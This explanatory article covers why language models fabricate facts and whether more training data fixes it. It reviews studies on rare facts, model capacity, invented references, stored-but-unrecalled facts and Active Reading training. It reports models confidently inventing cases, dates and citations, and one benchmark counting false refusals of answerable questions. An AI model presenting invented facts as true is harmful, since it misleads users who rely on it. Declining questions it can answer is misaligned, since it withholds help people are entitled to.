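# Why more training data does not stop language models from making things up

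## What is a model's training distribution, and what counts as fabrication?

A large language model is a program that continues text with words that are likely to come next, based on the text it learned from. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to answer questions. Much of their output is accurate, but some is false and reads just like the rest, such as a wrong birthday, a nonexistent book or an invented court case. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites an early example in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they had believed were real.

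The obvious way to fix a model that gets a subject wrong is to train it on more text about that subject. In a product where people may ask anything, whether this can work depends on what the training covered and what the model produces when a question falls outside it.

### How a model comes to state facts

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. During training, a program feeds in real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make that token a little more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of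 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the training text is true or false.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Few developers describe it fully, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, these three steps took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors.

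Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better-graded replies more likely. The grades may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the Olmo project, these later stages took about nine days.

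A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. A model can also draw on text in the prompt, such as a contract that the user pastes in or search results that the product fetches, and it can often use this text correctly even if the text wasn't in its training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scores the two abilities separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70% on staying faithful to a supplied document and 31% on answering hard factual questions from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36% and 57%. These results show that a good score on one test is a poor guide to the score on the other. Because the two tests use different questions, the gap between a model's scores does not measure how much a document helps.

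### Four ways to fall outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of texts and tasks that a model was trained on, together with how often each appears. Albert Einstein's birthday and a retired teacher's may both be in the data, but the first appears in many documents and the second in perhaps one obituary. A request is out-of-distribution if the training data covered its subject or form rarely or not at all. This can happen in four different ways.

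A question may be about a rare fact. Cheng and colleagues drew the FACTS collection from things that many users want to know, and one of its questions is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answer, Tommy Morgan, is on Wikipedia, so most models have probably seen it. Yet the five openly available models that the team used as a filter all failed such questions. The weights may still contain the fact, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models often store rare facts but cannot recall them.

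A fact may also be absent from the training data. For example, a customer may ask what refunds a company's internal handbook allows, when the handbook was never public. Unpublished results are also absent, as is everything after the training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that, in December 2024, names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris had hosted them that summer.

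Sometimes a user asks about something that does not exist. A traveller who half remembers a name might ask for a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. No such shop exists, but the illustrative reply in *HalluLens* calls it well known for its collection of novels. Bang and colleagues created other questions of this kind by splicing real names together, producing animal names such as "Penapis lusitanica". More training data does not easily resolve these cases, because a name missing from the training text may belong to a small, real shop or to nothing at all.

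In the remaining case, the fact is familiar but the form of the question is not. A model may correctly name an actor's mother but fail when given the mother's name and asked for her famous child. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that models handle such reversed questions well when they can choose from listed answers but struggle when they must produce the answer themselves. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may also be unlikely in training data. That is debatable, since the riddle is old and has many printed versions, but the general point holds for stranger wordings and for languages that are scarce in the data.

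### A gradual boundary that users cannot see

There is no sharp boundary between these cases, or between them and ordinary questions. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages and sorted the pages into ten groups by how central each is in the network of links, as a stand-in for how often its content appears in training data. The models, most of them from 2024, weakened in different ways. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave a larger share of wrong answers on obscure pages. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had a fairly steady share of wrong answers among the questions it attempted, and gave more correct answers on better-known pages. Neither pattern suggests a sharp cutoff between pages the models can answer questions about and pages they can't. Larger changes in the input can have sharper effects. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that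 performance can drop abruptly when the input moves to a different language or to very specialised jargon.

Users cannot tell where a model's training distribution ends, because the model writes just as fluently outside it and developers of leading models publish little about their training data. Many products also add web search, so a user may not know whether an answer came from the model's weights or from a page it just retrieved.

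Researchers are not much better able to tell what a model's training data contains. Cheng and colleagues would ideally have built their search test from questions whose answers no model had seen in training, but they gave up on this because training data and cutoff dates differ from model to model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for most tests of factual knowledge, nobody has generally established that the pretraining data contains the answers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using a toy model trained from scratch on short stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then putting typing errors into the input. Those inputs are certainly out of distribution, whereas with a commercial model one can usually only infer that an input is.

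### What counts as fabrication

Fabrication means a specific, plausible, but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Most researchers call it hallucination. Invented characters in a story the user asked for don't count, because nobody presents them as real. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives the example of a model that answers "Sarah Collins in 2022" when asked who first travelled to Mars.

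Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model that had learned one wrong date from a web page would probably have repeated it, so the three different answers suggest that the model made them up.

Repeating a false source is a different fault. If many pages in the training data contain the same misconception, a model that reproduces it has learned the data accurately, and the remedy is cleaner data. An outdated answer also repeats a source, but one that was correct when it was written, so Bang and colleagues do not call the Tokyo answer a hallucination. They use the term for output that conflicts with the training data or the text in the prompt, and treat a mismatch with the world as a separate problem of factual accuracy.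 They argue persuasively that the two problems need different remedies. Fresh information corrects an outdated answer, whereas teaching a model to decline prevents inventions but adds no knowledge. However, people who cannot inspect the training data cannot apply this definition with any certainty, so most tests compare answers with the world.

Faulty reasoning is a separate kind of error. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the prompt contained all the information it needed. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hides the individual letters, and that a related model trained to reason step by step spelled the word out and got 1. Arithmetic mistakes are also reasoning errors. *HAD* (2025), a system for detecting hallucinations, labels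 errors of recall, errors of inference and invented entities separately, but counts them all as hallucination. A wrong answer on a test seldom shows which kind of error occurred, so published rates of "hallucination" usually include some of each.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies "I don't know." Abstention is not an error as defined above, but it can be unhelpful. Bang and colleagues count a "false refusal" whenever a model declines a question whose answer was presumably in its training data. The smallest Llama model they tested did so 83% of the time and answered only 9% of the questions correctly.

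### Scoring right answers, wrong answers and silence

Any useful score has to treat a wrong answer and an abstention differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, do this with three numbers. The models work without search or documents, under an instruction to answer only when confident. A second model then sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). If the right value is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The three measures are:

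- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct.
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which is correct minus wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. Jackson and colleagues call it the Omniscience Index.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%. Of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, it answered 10 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 60 − 10 = +50.

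The 25% hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one. The share of all its answers that were false is lower, at about 14% (10 of 70). A table of invented models shows how far the two figures can differ.

| Correct / wrong / declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 60% | 25% | 14% | +50 |
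| 60 / 40 / 0 | 60% | 100% | 40% | +20 |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 90% | 100% | 10% | +80 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | 0% | no answers | 0 |

The model in the third row answers nine in ten questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 100% because it never declines. Bang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the fourth column instead, which is wrong answers divided by answers attempted. The same replies from the model in the first row would give a hallucination rate of 14% in their benchmark and 25% in AA-Omniscience.

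The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A model that is right with probability q gains q − (1 − q) points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score whenever q exceeds one half. That threshold is lenient for medicine or law. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, and the model in the first row falls from +50 to −30, well below the model that declines every question.

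## What decides whether a model can recall a fact?

A model's ability to recall a fact depends largely on how often the fact appeared in its training data and how many weights the model has. It also depends on how the user asks, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it.

### How often the fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for two large collections of factual questions and compared the counts with the answers of models whose training data was public. The largest model, BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents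 mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

The counts of matching documents are rough. When the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. People who could see the relevant background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves.

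To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model already answered poorly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, so the missing documents may not account for the whole drop, but the experiment is still much better evidence of cause than the document counts alone.

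Collecting more general web text does little to cover rare facts, because it mostly adds copies of facts that the model has already seen many times. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections that different groups had gathered independently, and found that questions with little support in one mostly had little support in the others. The rank correlations between collections ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that ordering the questions by support gave the same order in both.

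### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how many facts a model of a given size can store. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models on the resulting biographies. Since they had generated the data, they could calculate how much information the facts contained. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so storing it takes log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits.

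After enough training, the models stored about two bits per weight, whatever their size and shape. At that rate, a birth date takes up about eight weights. A model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

"Enough training" meant that each fact appeared 1,000 times, nearly always worded differently in the main experiments. With 100 appearances, the models stored only one bit per weight. The rest of the training data also mattered. When seven-eighths of it was low-value text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, the same filler reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. The team also cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one by putting a special marker in front of the useful documents,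 much like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The models learned from the marker which documents were worth storing, without being told what it meant.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed trained models, as companies often do to make them cheaper to run. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce the models' capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. A model already full of facts would lose some of them at 4 bits.

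Other experiments give different figures. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses random data to estimate that GPT-type models can store 3.6 bits per weight. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue that earlier teams underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned their models too little. Basareh's team trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a one-layer model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

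If large models behaved this way, they could hold far more facts than the older estimates suggest. However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which has a separate row of weights for every name and grew along with the number of facts. Random facts cannot be compressed, so the storage the whole model needs must still grow at least in proportion to their number. The experiment is good evidence that a model's layers can look facts up efficiently, but it does not yet establish that a large commercial model has room for many more facts per weight.

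Models trained on ordinary text also recall more obscure facts as they get larger. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint from the company Pine AI, Li (2026) asked 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, up to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised scores by a similar number of points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. That figure is probably a little high, because Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model had answered correctly and a stronger one had missed.

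Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For these, Li found that the total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number used per token. He also found that newer models did no measurably better on these questions than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. A model can work out an arithmetic answer by a general method, but it has to store the year a particular museum opened.

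Li's running example is an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. GPT-4o had stored enough to recognise the contest but too little to answer questions about it, which makes fabrication hard for a user to spot.

### A formula that combines size and frequency

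In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined both factors in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. OpenAlex, a public index of research, lists 8.5 million works on one topic, health, but only 32 on another, school dropout prevention in rural areas. The prompt told the models to supply only the list, which left them little room to say they knew no suitable papers.

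The models produced 8,913 references, and an automatic service called SourceVerify looked each one up in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues. It compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier, raising the reference's score for each detail that matched and lowering it for each that was contradicted. Another model judged whether the reference fitted the topic, and the team multiplied this result by the SourceVerify score to get a quality score. A real, relevant paper with every detail right scores 1, and a completely invented one scores about 0.

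For 16 models that use all their weights on every token, the best fit was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights, S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P has to be in billions, since otherwise even the smallest model would score almost 1 on every topic. The formula then gives 0.69 for a model with 405 billion weights on a topic with 38,000 works (about the average for the 24 topics on a logarithmic scale). The two models of that size in the study averaged 0.64 and 0.70.

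Suppose a model scores 0.50 on a topic, so the expression in brackets equals zero. Ten times as much literature on the topic raises log₁₀ S by 1 and the expression to 0.46, which gives a score of σ(0.46), or about 0.61. Ten times as many weights raise the expression to 1.48, which gives a score of about 0.81. The same increases have less effect when the score starts near 0 or 1.

| Starting quality | With 10 times the literature | With 10 times the weights |
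|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and the amount of literature adds another 18 points. Much of the rest presumably comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of the same size, averaged 0.05. Even within one family, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and the later Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.45. A developer can therefore use a model's size to make a first guess at its recall, but this is a poor substitute for testing the model.

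### Why a rare fact gets lost

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by comparing signal with noise. In their account, a model represents each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. There are many more facts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and reading out one fact also picks up a little of many others. Researchers call this superposition. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

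A model recalls a fact when the signal is stronger than the noise. The signal is how strongly the model has stored the fact, and it grows each time the training data repeats the fact. The noise comes from overlap between stored facts, and a larger model has less of it because it has more dimensions. A larger model can therefore recall some facts that appeared less often in its training data, while a small model can recall only those repeated very often.

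Reaching rare facts this way takes a lot of resources because frequency falls so steeply from common facts to rare ones. The curve the team fitted for the 65,026 research concepts in OpenAlex implies that the thousandth most common concept appears about 1/4,900 as often as the most common one.

The team offers this account as motivation for the formula and does not claim to have derived the formula from it. They did not examine the models' internals, and other mechanisms could produce a similar S-shaped curve. But another result supports a role for frequency. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while the median for the 405-billion-weight version was 806. Highly cited papers appear in many reference lists, so a small model should learn them first, and a larger one should also learn less cited papers.

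The curve has three parts, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. On the floor, a model mostly fills in a template. Only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used 62 first-author surnames in 236 references and included a "Smith" for all 24 topics.

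Between its lowest and highest levels, recall improves steadily with model size and with how often a fact appears in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B gave fully correct references 30% of the time and references that the checking service could not verify at all 42% of the time. The figures were 63% and 18% for the 70B version, and 72% and 13% for the largest. Many of the remaining references were to real papers but had a wrong year, journal or co-author. These may be more troublesome than invented papers, because a quick search for the title finds a real paper.

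Further growth improves scores little once they are near the ceiling. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.85. These scores also reflect how well the references fit the topic, so a score of 0.81 does not mean that 19% of them were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 for authenticity alone, but its overall score was lower because some of its papers did not fit the topic well.

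### What the rarest topic would take

An average also hides large differences between topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the second topic, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

The published coefficients, which are rounded, give a lower figure. A quality of 0.90 requires the expression in brackets to equal 2.20. With S = 32, the literature contributes 0.69, so log₁₀ P must be (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69)/1.48, or about 4.52, which is 33 trillion weights. Moving the first coefficient by one standard error, from 1.48 to 1.39 or 1.57, while holding the others fixed, changes the answer to 66 or 18 trillion. The estimate is therefore accurate only to within a factor of a few, and it extends the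 curve far beyond any model in the study. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues made a similar projection from the BLOOM models and got between a quadrillion and a quintillion weights for rare questions. The two projections used different tests and targets, so their numbers are not comparable, but both imply that a model would need a huge number of weights to recall rare facts through growth alone.

The formula cannot prove that more text on a topic would raise a given model's score, because the team observed existing models and did not vary the training data. The number of works in OpenAlex is also only a stand-in for what the training data contained. It reflects two effects at once, since a large literature repeats its famous papers more often and also offers more papers to choose from. A model that must name ten papers on health can pick the ten it has stored best out of millions. For rural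 school dropout, OpenAlex lists 32 works, and the model may have seen few of them. Part of the apparent effect of frequency could therefore come from the number of papers available to choose from.

References are also only one kind of fact, and an unusually exacting one. All the topics were in English. Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four authors ran the validation without his ratings. The service agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never rated an invented reference as real. The team released most of the underlying data for others to check.

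### Facts that a model stores but cannot produce

None of these tests can show whether a fact the model fails to recall is missing from its weights or stored there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, from a team at Google Research and the Technion, tries to distinguish the two with a benchmark called WikiProfile, which contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

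To find out whether a model has stored this fact, the team gives it the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name and asks it to continue. In a second version, the passage ends with a question about the bassist's name. The model responds to each version eight times. The team counts a fact as encoded if right responses outnumber wrong ones in at least one version, leaving out responses that are not clearly either.

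A fact counts as known only if the model can also answer questions about it without the passage. The model gets two differently worded questions about who the bassist was and two reversed questions about which band Paterson formed with the three others. It must get more than half of its responses right on all four questions. It first answers directly and then with thinking, which means writing intermediate text before answering. The storage test never allows thinking, so that a model cannot pass it by working out the answer.

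Together, the two tests sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two leading models from late 2025 and two small open models from Google, with 27 billion and 1 billion weights.

| Profile | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded and not known | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
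| Encoded, known only with thinking | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded and known without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they encode but fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. With thinking, that share falls to 11–12%. Most of these models' errors on this benchmark therefore concern facts that their weights already contain. The smallest Gemma model has not encoded most of the facts.

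The definitions make the gap look wider than a typical user would find it. A fact counts as "encoded" if the model passes either of two tests, but as "known" only if it answers all four questions correctly, including two reversed ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 did not meet the standard for "known" on about 35% of the facts it had encoded. Counting only the two forward questions would lower the figure to 17%, which is still substantial given that the model could complete the original passage.

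### Rare facts and reversed questions

A Wikipedia page's traffic has little effect on whether a model encodes its facts but a large effect on whether the model can recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 85% of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages without thinking, but only 63% of those from the least-visited. Older work, including that of Kandpal and colleagues, attributed failures on rare facts mainly to models not having learned them. For leading models and facts that appear in Wikipedia, that now seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

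The trouble models have with reversed questions is called the reversal curse. A model learns by predicting the next token, so a passage that begins with the band Love and Money and ends with its bassist, Paterson, gives the model practice in recalling the bassist from the band, but not the band from the bassist. GPT-5 could answer the forward questions for 83% of its encoded facts and the reversed questions for 74%.

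*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds that models can answer reversed questions in multiple-choice form, and takes this as a sign that they have learned the link in both directions but have difficulty recalling it in one. A simpler explanation is that when "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can start from the band and check whether Paterson belongs to it, which needs only the forward link. The result fits both explanations. The difference matters little to a user, who has no list of options to offer.

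### What thinking recovers

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for the least-visited pages and by 11 points for the most-visited. It reduced GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Across models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of facts that were not encoded.

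Recalling these facts takes no chain of deductions. Thinking probably helps because the model writes down related details, such as the band's city or its early members, which recreate some of the context in which the fact first appeared in training. Another possible explanation is that thinking only makes the answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. The team rejects this for the models trained to think, because their answers also became more consistent, and they got more questions right nearly every time.

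The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, behaved differently. They produced at least one right answer more often but were less reliable overall, so a developer cannot count on getting the same benefit from prompting alone.

Thinking also helped less with scholarly references. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, it raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered the 14-billion-weight version's score from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32-billion-weight version's from 0.29 to 0.21. These models are smaller than GPT-5, and the study was not designed to compare the two modes. But we would expect this result if the references were mostly missing from the weights, since there would then be little for thinking to recover.

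### Why Wikipedia is a favourable case

Leading models have stored almost every fact in one study, while a model with 1.6 trillion weights struggles with an obscure topic in another, probably because the studies tested different kinds of facts. Developers nearly always include Wikipedia in their training data, and other websites copy and reword its articles, so even the least-visited page in WikiProfile comes from one of the best-covered sources there is. The WikiProfile team also picked facts that models were likely to have stored, because it wanted to test small models too.

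A paper on rural school dropout may appear in full in one place and in a handful of reference lists. Many of Li's questions are about work this obscure. They ask for a researcher's field and one real piece of that person's work, and even the model with 1.6 trillion weights could not answer reliably for people whose work had 10 to 50 citations. A model is even less likely to recall documents that a company has never published. The 95–98% figure therefore applies to fairly prominent encyclopedic facts, and is not evidence that a model knows the details of a specialised field, let alone those of a private handbook.

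Some of the failures on references could also be failures of recall. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the models had stored the papers, so we can't tell how many of the missing papers a model might have named if given the right opening sentence.

### Which failures more data could mend

More text on a subject should help when the facts are missing or only weakly stored, and most of all when the model is already close to recalling them. By the formula, a model with 405 billion weights would need about 800 works on a topic to reach a quality of 0.50, and one with 70 billion would need about 220,000. A model with 8 billion weights would need around 240 million, far more than exist on any of the 24 topics. These figures come from comparing topics, not from adding documents, so they don't establish how many documents to add. But they do suggest that a small model will have gaps that a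 larger literature would not have closed.

With targeted training data, the developer can choose which facts to repeat. A thousand rewordings of one handbook keep strengthening the same facts, much like the 1,000 appearances in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, whereas a thousand more papers on a topic mostly add new facts. Methods such as Active Reading, in which a model writes its own study material from a document, use this kind of repetition.

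If the fact is already in the weights, another copy of the same passage is unlikely to help much. The model lacks practice in recalling the fact from other directions, so adding text that states it in reverse order, or as questions and answers, is more promising. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* did not test such training, and such training would help only with the facts and kinds of question that the developer thought of. Having the model think before it answers can be used on any question, but it makes answers slower and more expensive.

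Some gaps remain however much data the developer adds, such as events that happen after the data is collected and things that do not exist. A great many facts also appear only once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination applies to these. Because the model has a fixed number of weights in which to store everything, adding a lot of low-value text to capture a few useful facts may make it worse at recalling the rare facts it has seen.

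## Does training on chosen documents make a model accurate about them?

Training on chosen documents largely does make a model accurate about them, if the developer first turns each document into a large amount of varied text. A small model trained this way answered questions about a few thousand Wikipedia articles from memory as well as it did when shown the right article. But the cost rises steeply with the number of documents, and developers who have tried to improve a model on a whole field, such as medicine, have had much less consistent results.

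### How Active Reading works

The usual way to teach a model a set of documents is to show it those documents more often, but this mostly teaches it their wording. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model write its own study material. The method, developed at Meta, has three steps:

1. The model receives a document and proposes ways to study it. For an article on a historical period, it might suggest putting the events on a timeline. Other strategies include rewording the text, setting quiz questions and drawing analogies.
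2. For each strategy, a separate prompt asks the model to apply it to the document. Each reply is a new text that presents the document's facts in a different way.
3. The team trains the model on these texts by ordinary next-token prediction, and mixes in 10% of general web text to protect the model's other abilities.

The first step has two versions. The general prompt asks for strategies for remembering everything in the document. The task-specific prompt also describes what the reader is preparing for, such as a trivia competition. The model then lists questions that cover the whole document and writes a study strategy for each one.

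Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write synthetic texts and trained the same model on them. They tested it on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure factual questions, each with a Wikipedia article as a reference, and trained it on those articles. The synthetic text came to about 4 billion words, more than a million for each test question.

The second test, FinanceBench, consists of questions about the financial filings of public companies. Some only require finding information in a filing, while others also require calculation or reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct. The first seven rows are for the 8B model.

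| Training or help | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Documents repeated | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 44 | 18 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 48 | 44 | 17 |
| Active Reading, general | 63 | 66 | 27 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66 | 61 | 25 |
| No further training, but document supplied | 66 | 85 | 44 |
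| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, document supplied | 91 | 92 | 57 |

On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading raised accuracy from 7% to 66%, which equals the untrained model's score with the article in its prompt. That is a large gain, but the untrained model is a weak comparison because it is small and had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A larger model with that fine-tuning scored 91% with the same articles. Lin and colleagues also reported the best of the versions they saved during training, which slightly favours the trained models.

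On FinanceBench, supplying the document beat training on it by about 19 points on questions that only require finding information and about 17 points on the whole test. Lin and colleagues attribute the low overall score to questions that need further reasoning, for which supplying the document still helps more than training on it.

The researchers also looked into why Active Reading beats simpler methods. Its texts were more varied, and they think this made the difference. To test whether its texts also included more of the answers, they had a larger model check whether each method's synthetic texts contained enough to answer 100 of the questions. Most questions were answerable from about 75 pieces of text per document, whichever method had produced them, and the synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more than Active Reading did. An effect of variety would fit the evidence that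 models recall a fact more easily from some starting points than from others. But the researchers compared only a few methods and did not vary diversity by itself, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The quality of the model that writes the texts seems to matter less. The 8B model scored 62% after training on texts written by the 70B model, a little lower than after training on texts it had written itself.

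### What happens as the number of documents grows

The articles behind SimpleWikiQA make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues expanded the training set to include four times and then sixteen times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Even the largest set covered less than 2% of Wikipedia.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, was too low. Developers usually keep it low during fine-tuning so that the model does not lose what it has already learned. When the team raised it thirtyfold, the model did worse on NaturalQuestions, a test of general factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text.

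Adding more ordinary pretraining text repaired the damage. In every run, the team gave the model 5,000 training steps on the target articles, but they mixed in increasing amounts of other text, half of it study texts on the rest of Wikipedia and half ordinary text. When the target articles made up 2.5% of the data, the model regained its earlier performance on both NaturalQuestions and the target questions. That run used about 840 billion tokens, forty times as many as fine-tuning on the target articles alone.

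The weaker models in this series still gave fluent answers. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, whom the source article lists as the winner for another year. Lin and colleagues argue that such replies show the models had not simply lost the ability to answer questions. The researchers do not know why ordinary text, mostly unrelated to the target articles, helps a model learn them.

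They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced a trillion tokens of study text. They trained WikiExpert on four passes through this text plus an equal amount of ordinary text. The total was 8 trillion tokens, more than in the first and longest stage of Olmo 3's training.

WikiExpert correctly answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, the larger collection that SimpleWikiQA comes from, while the original Llama model answered 7.3%. WikiExpert also beat a Llama model with 405 billion weights, which scored 17.1%, and nearly matched DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and scored 24.9%. The gains were small on questions about better-known facts, from 29% to 31% on NaturalQuestions and from 64% to 69% on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

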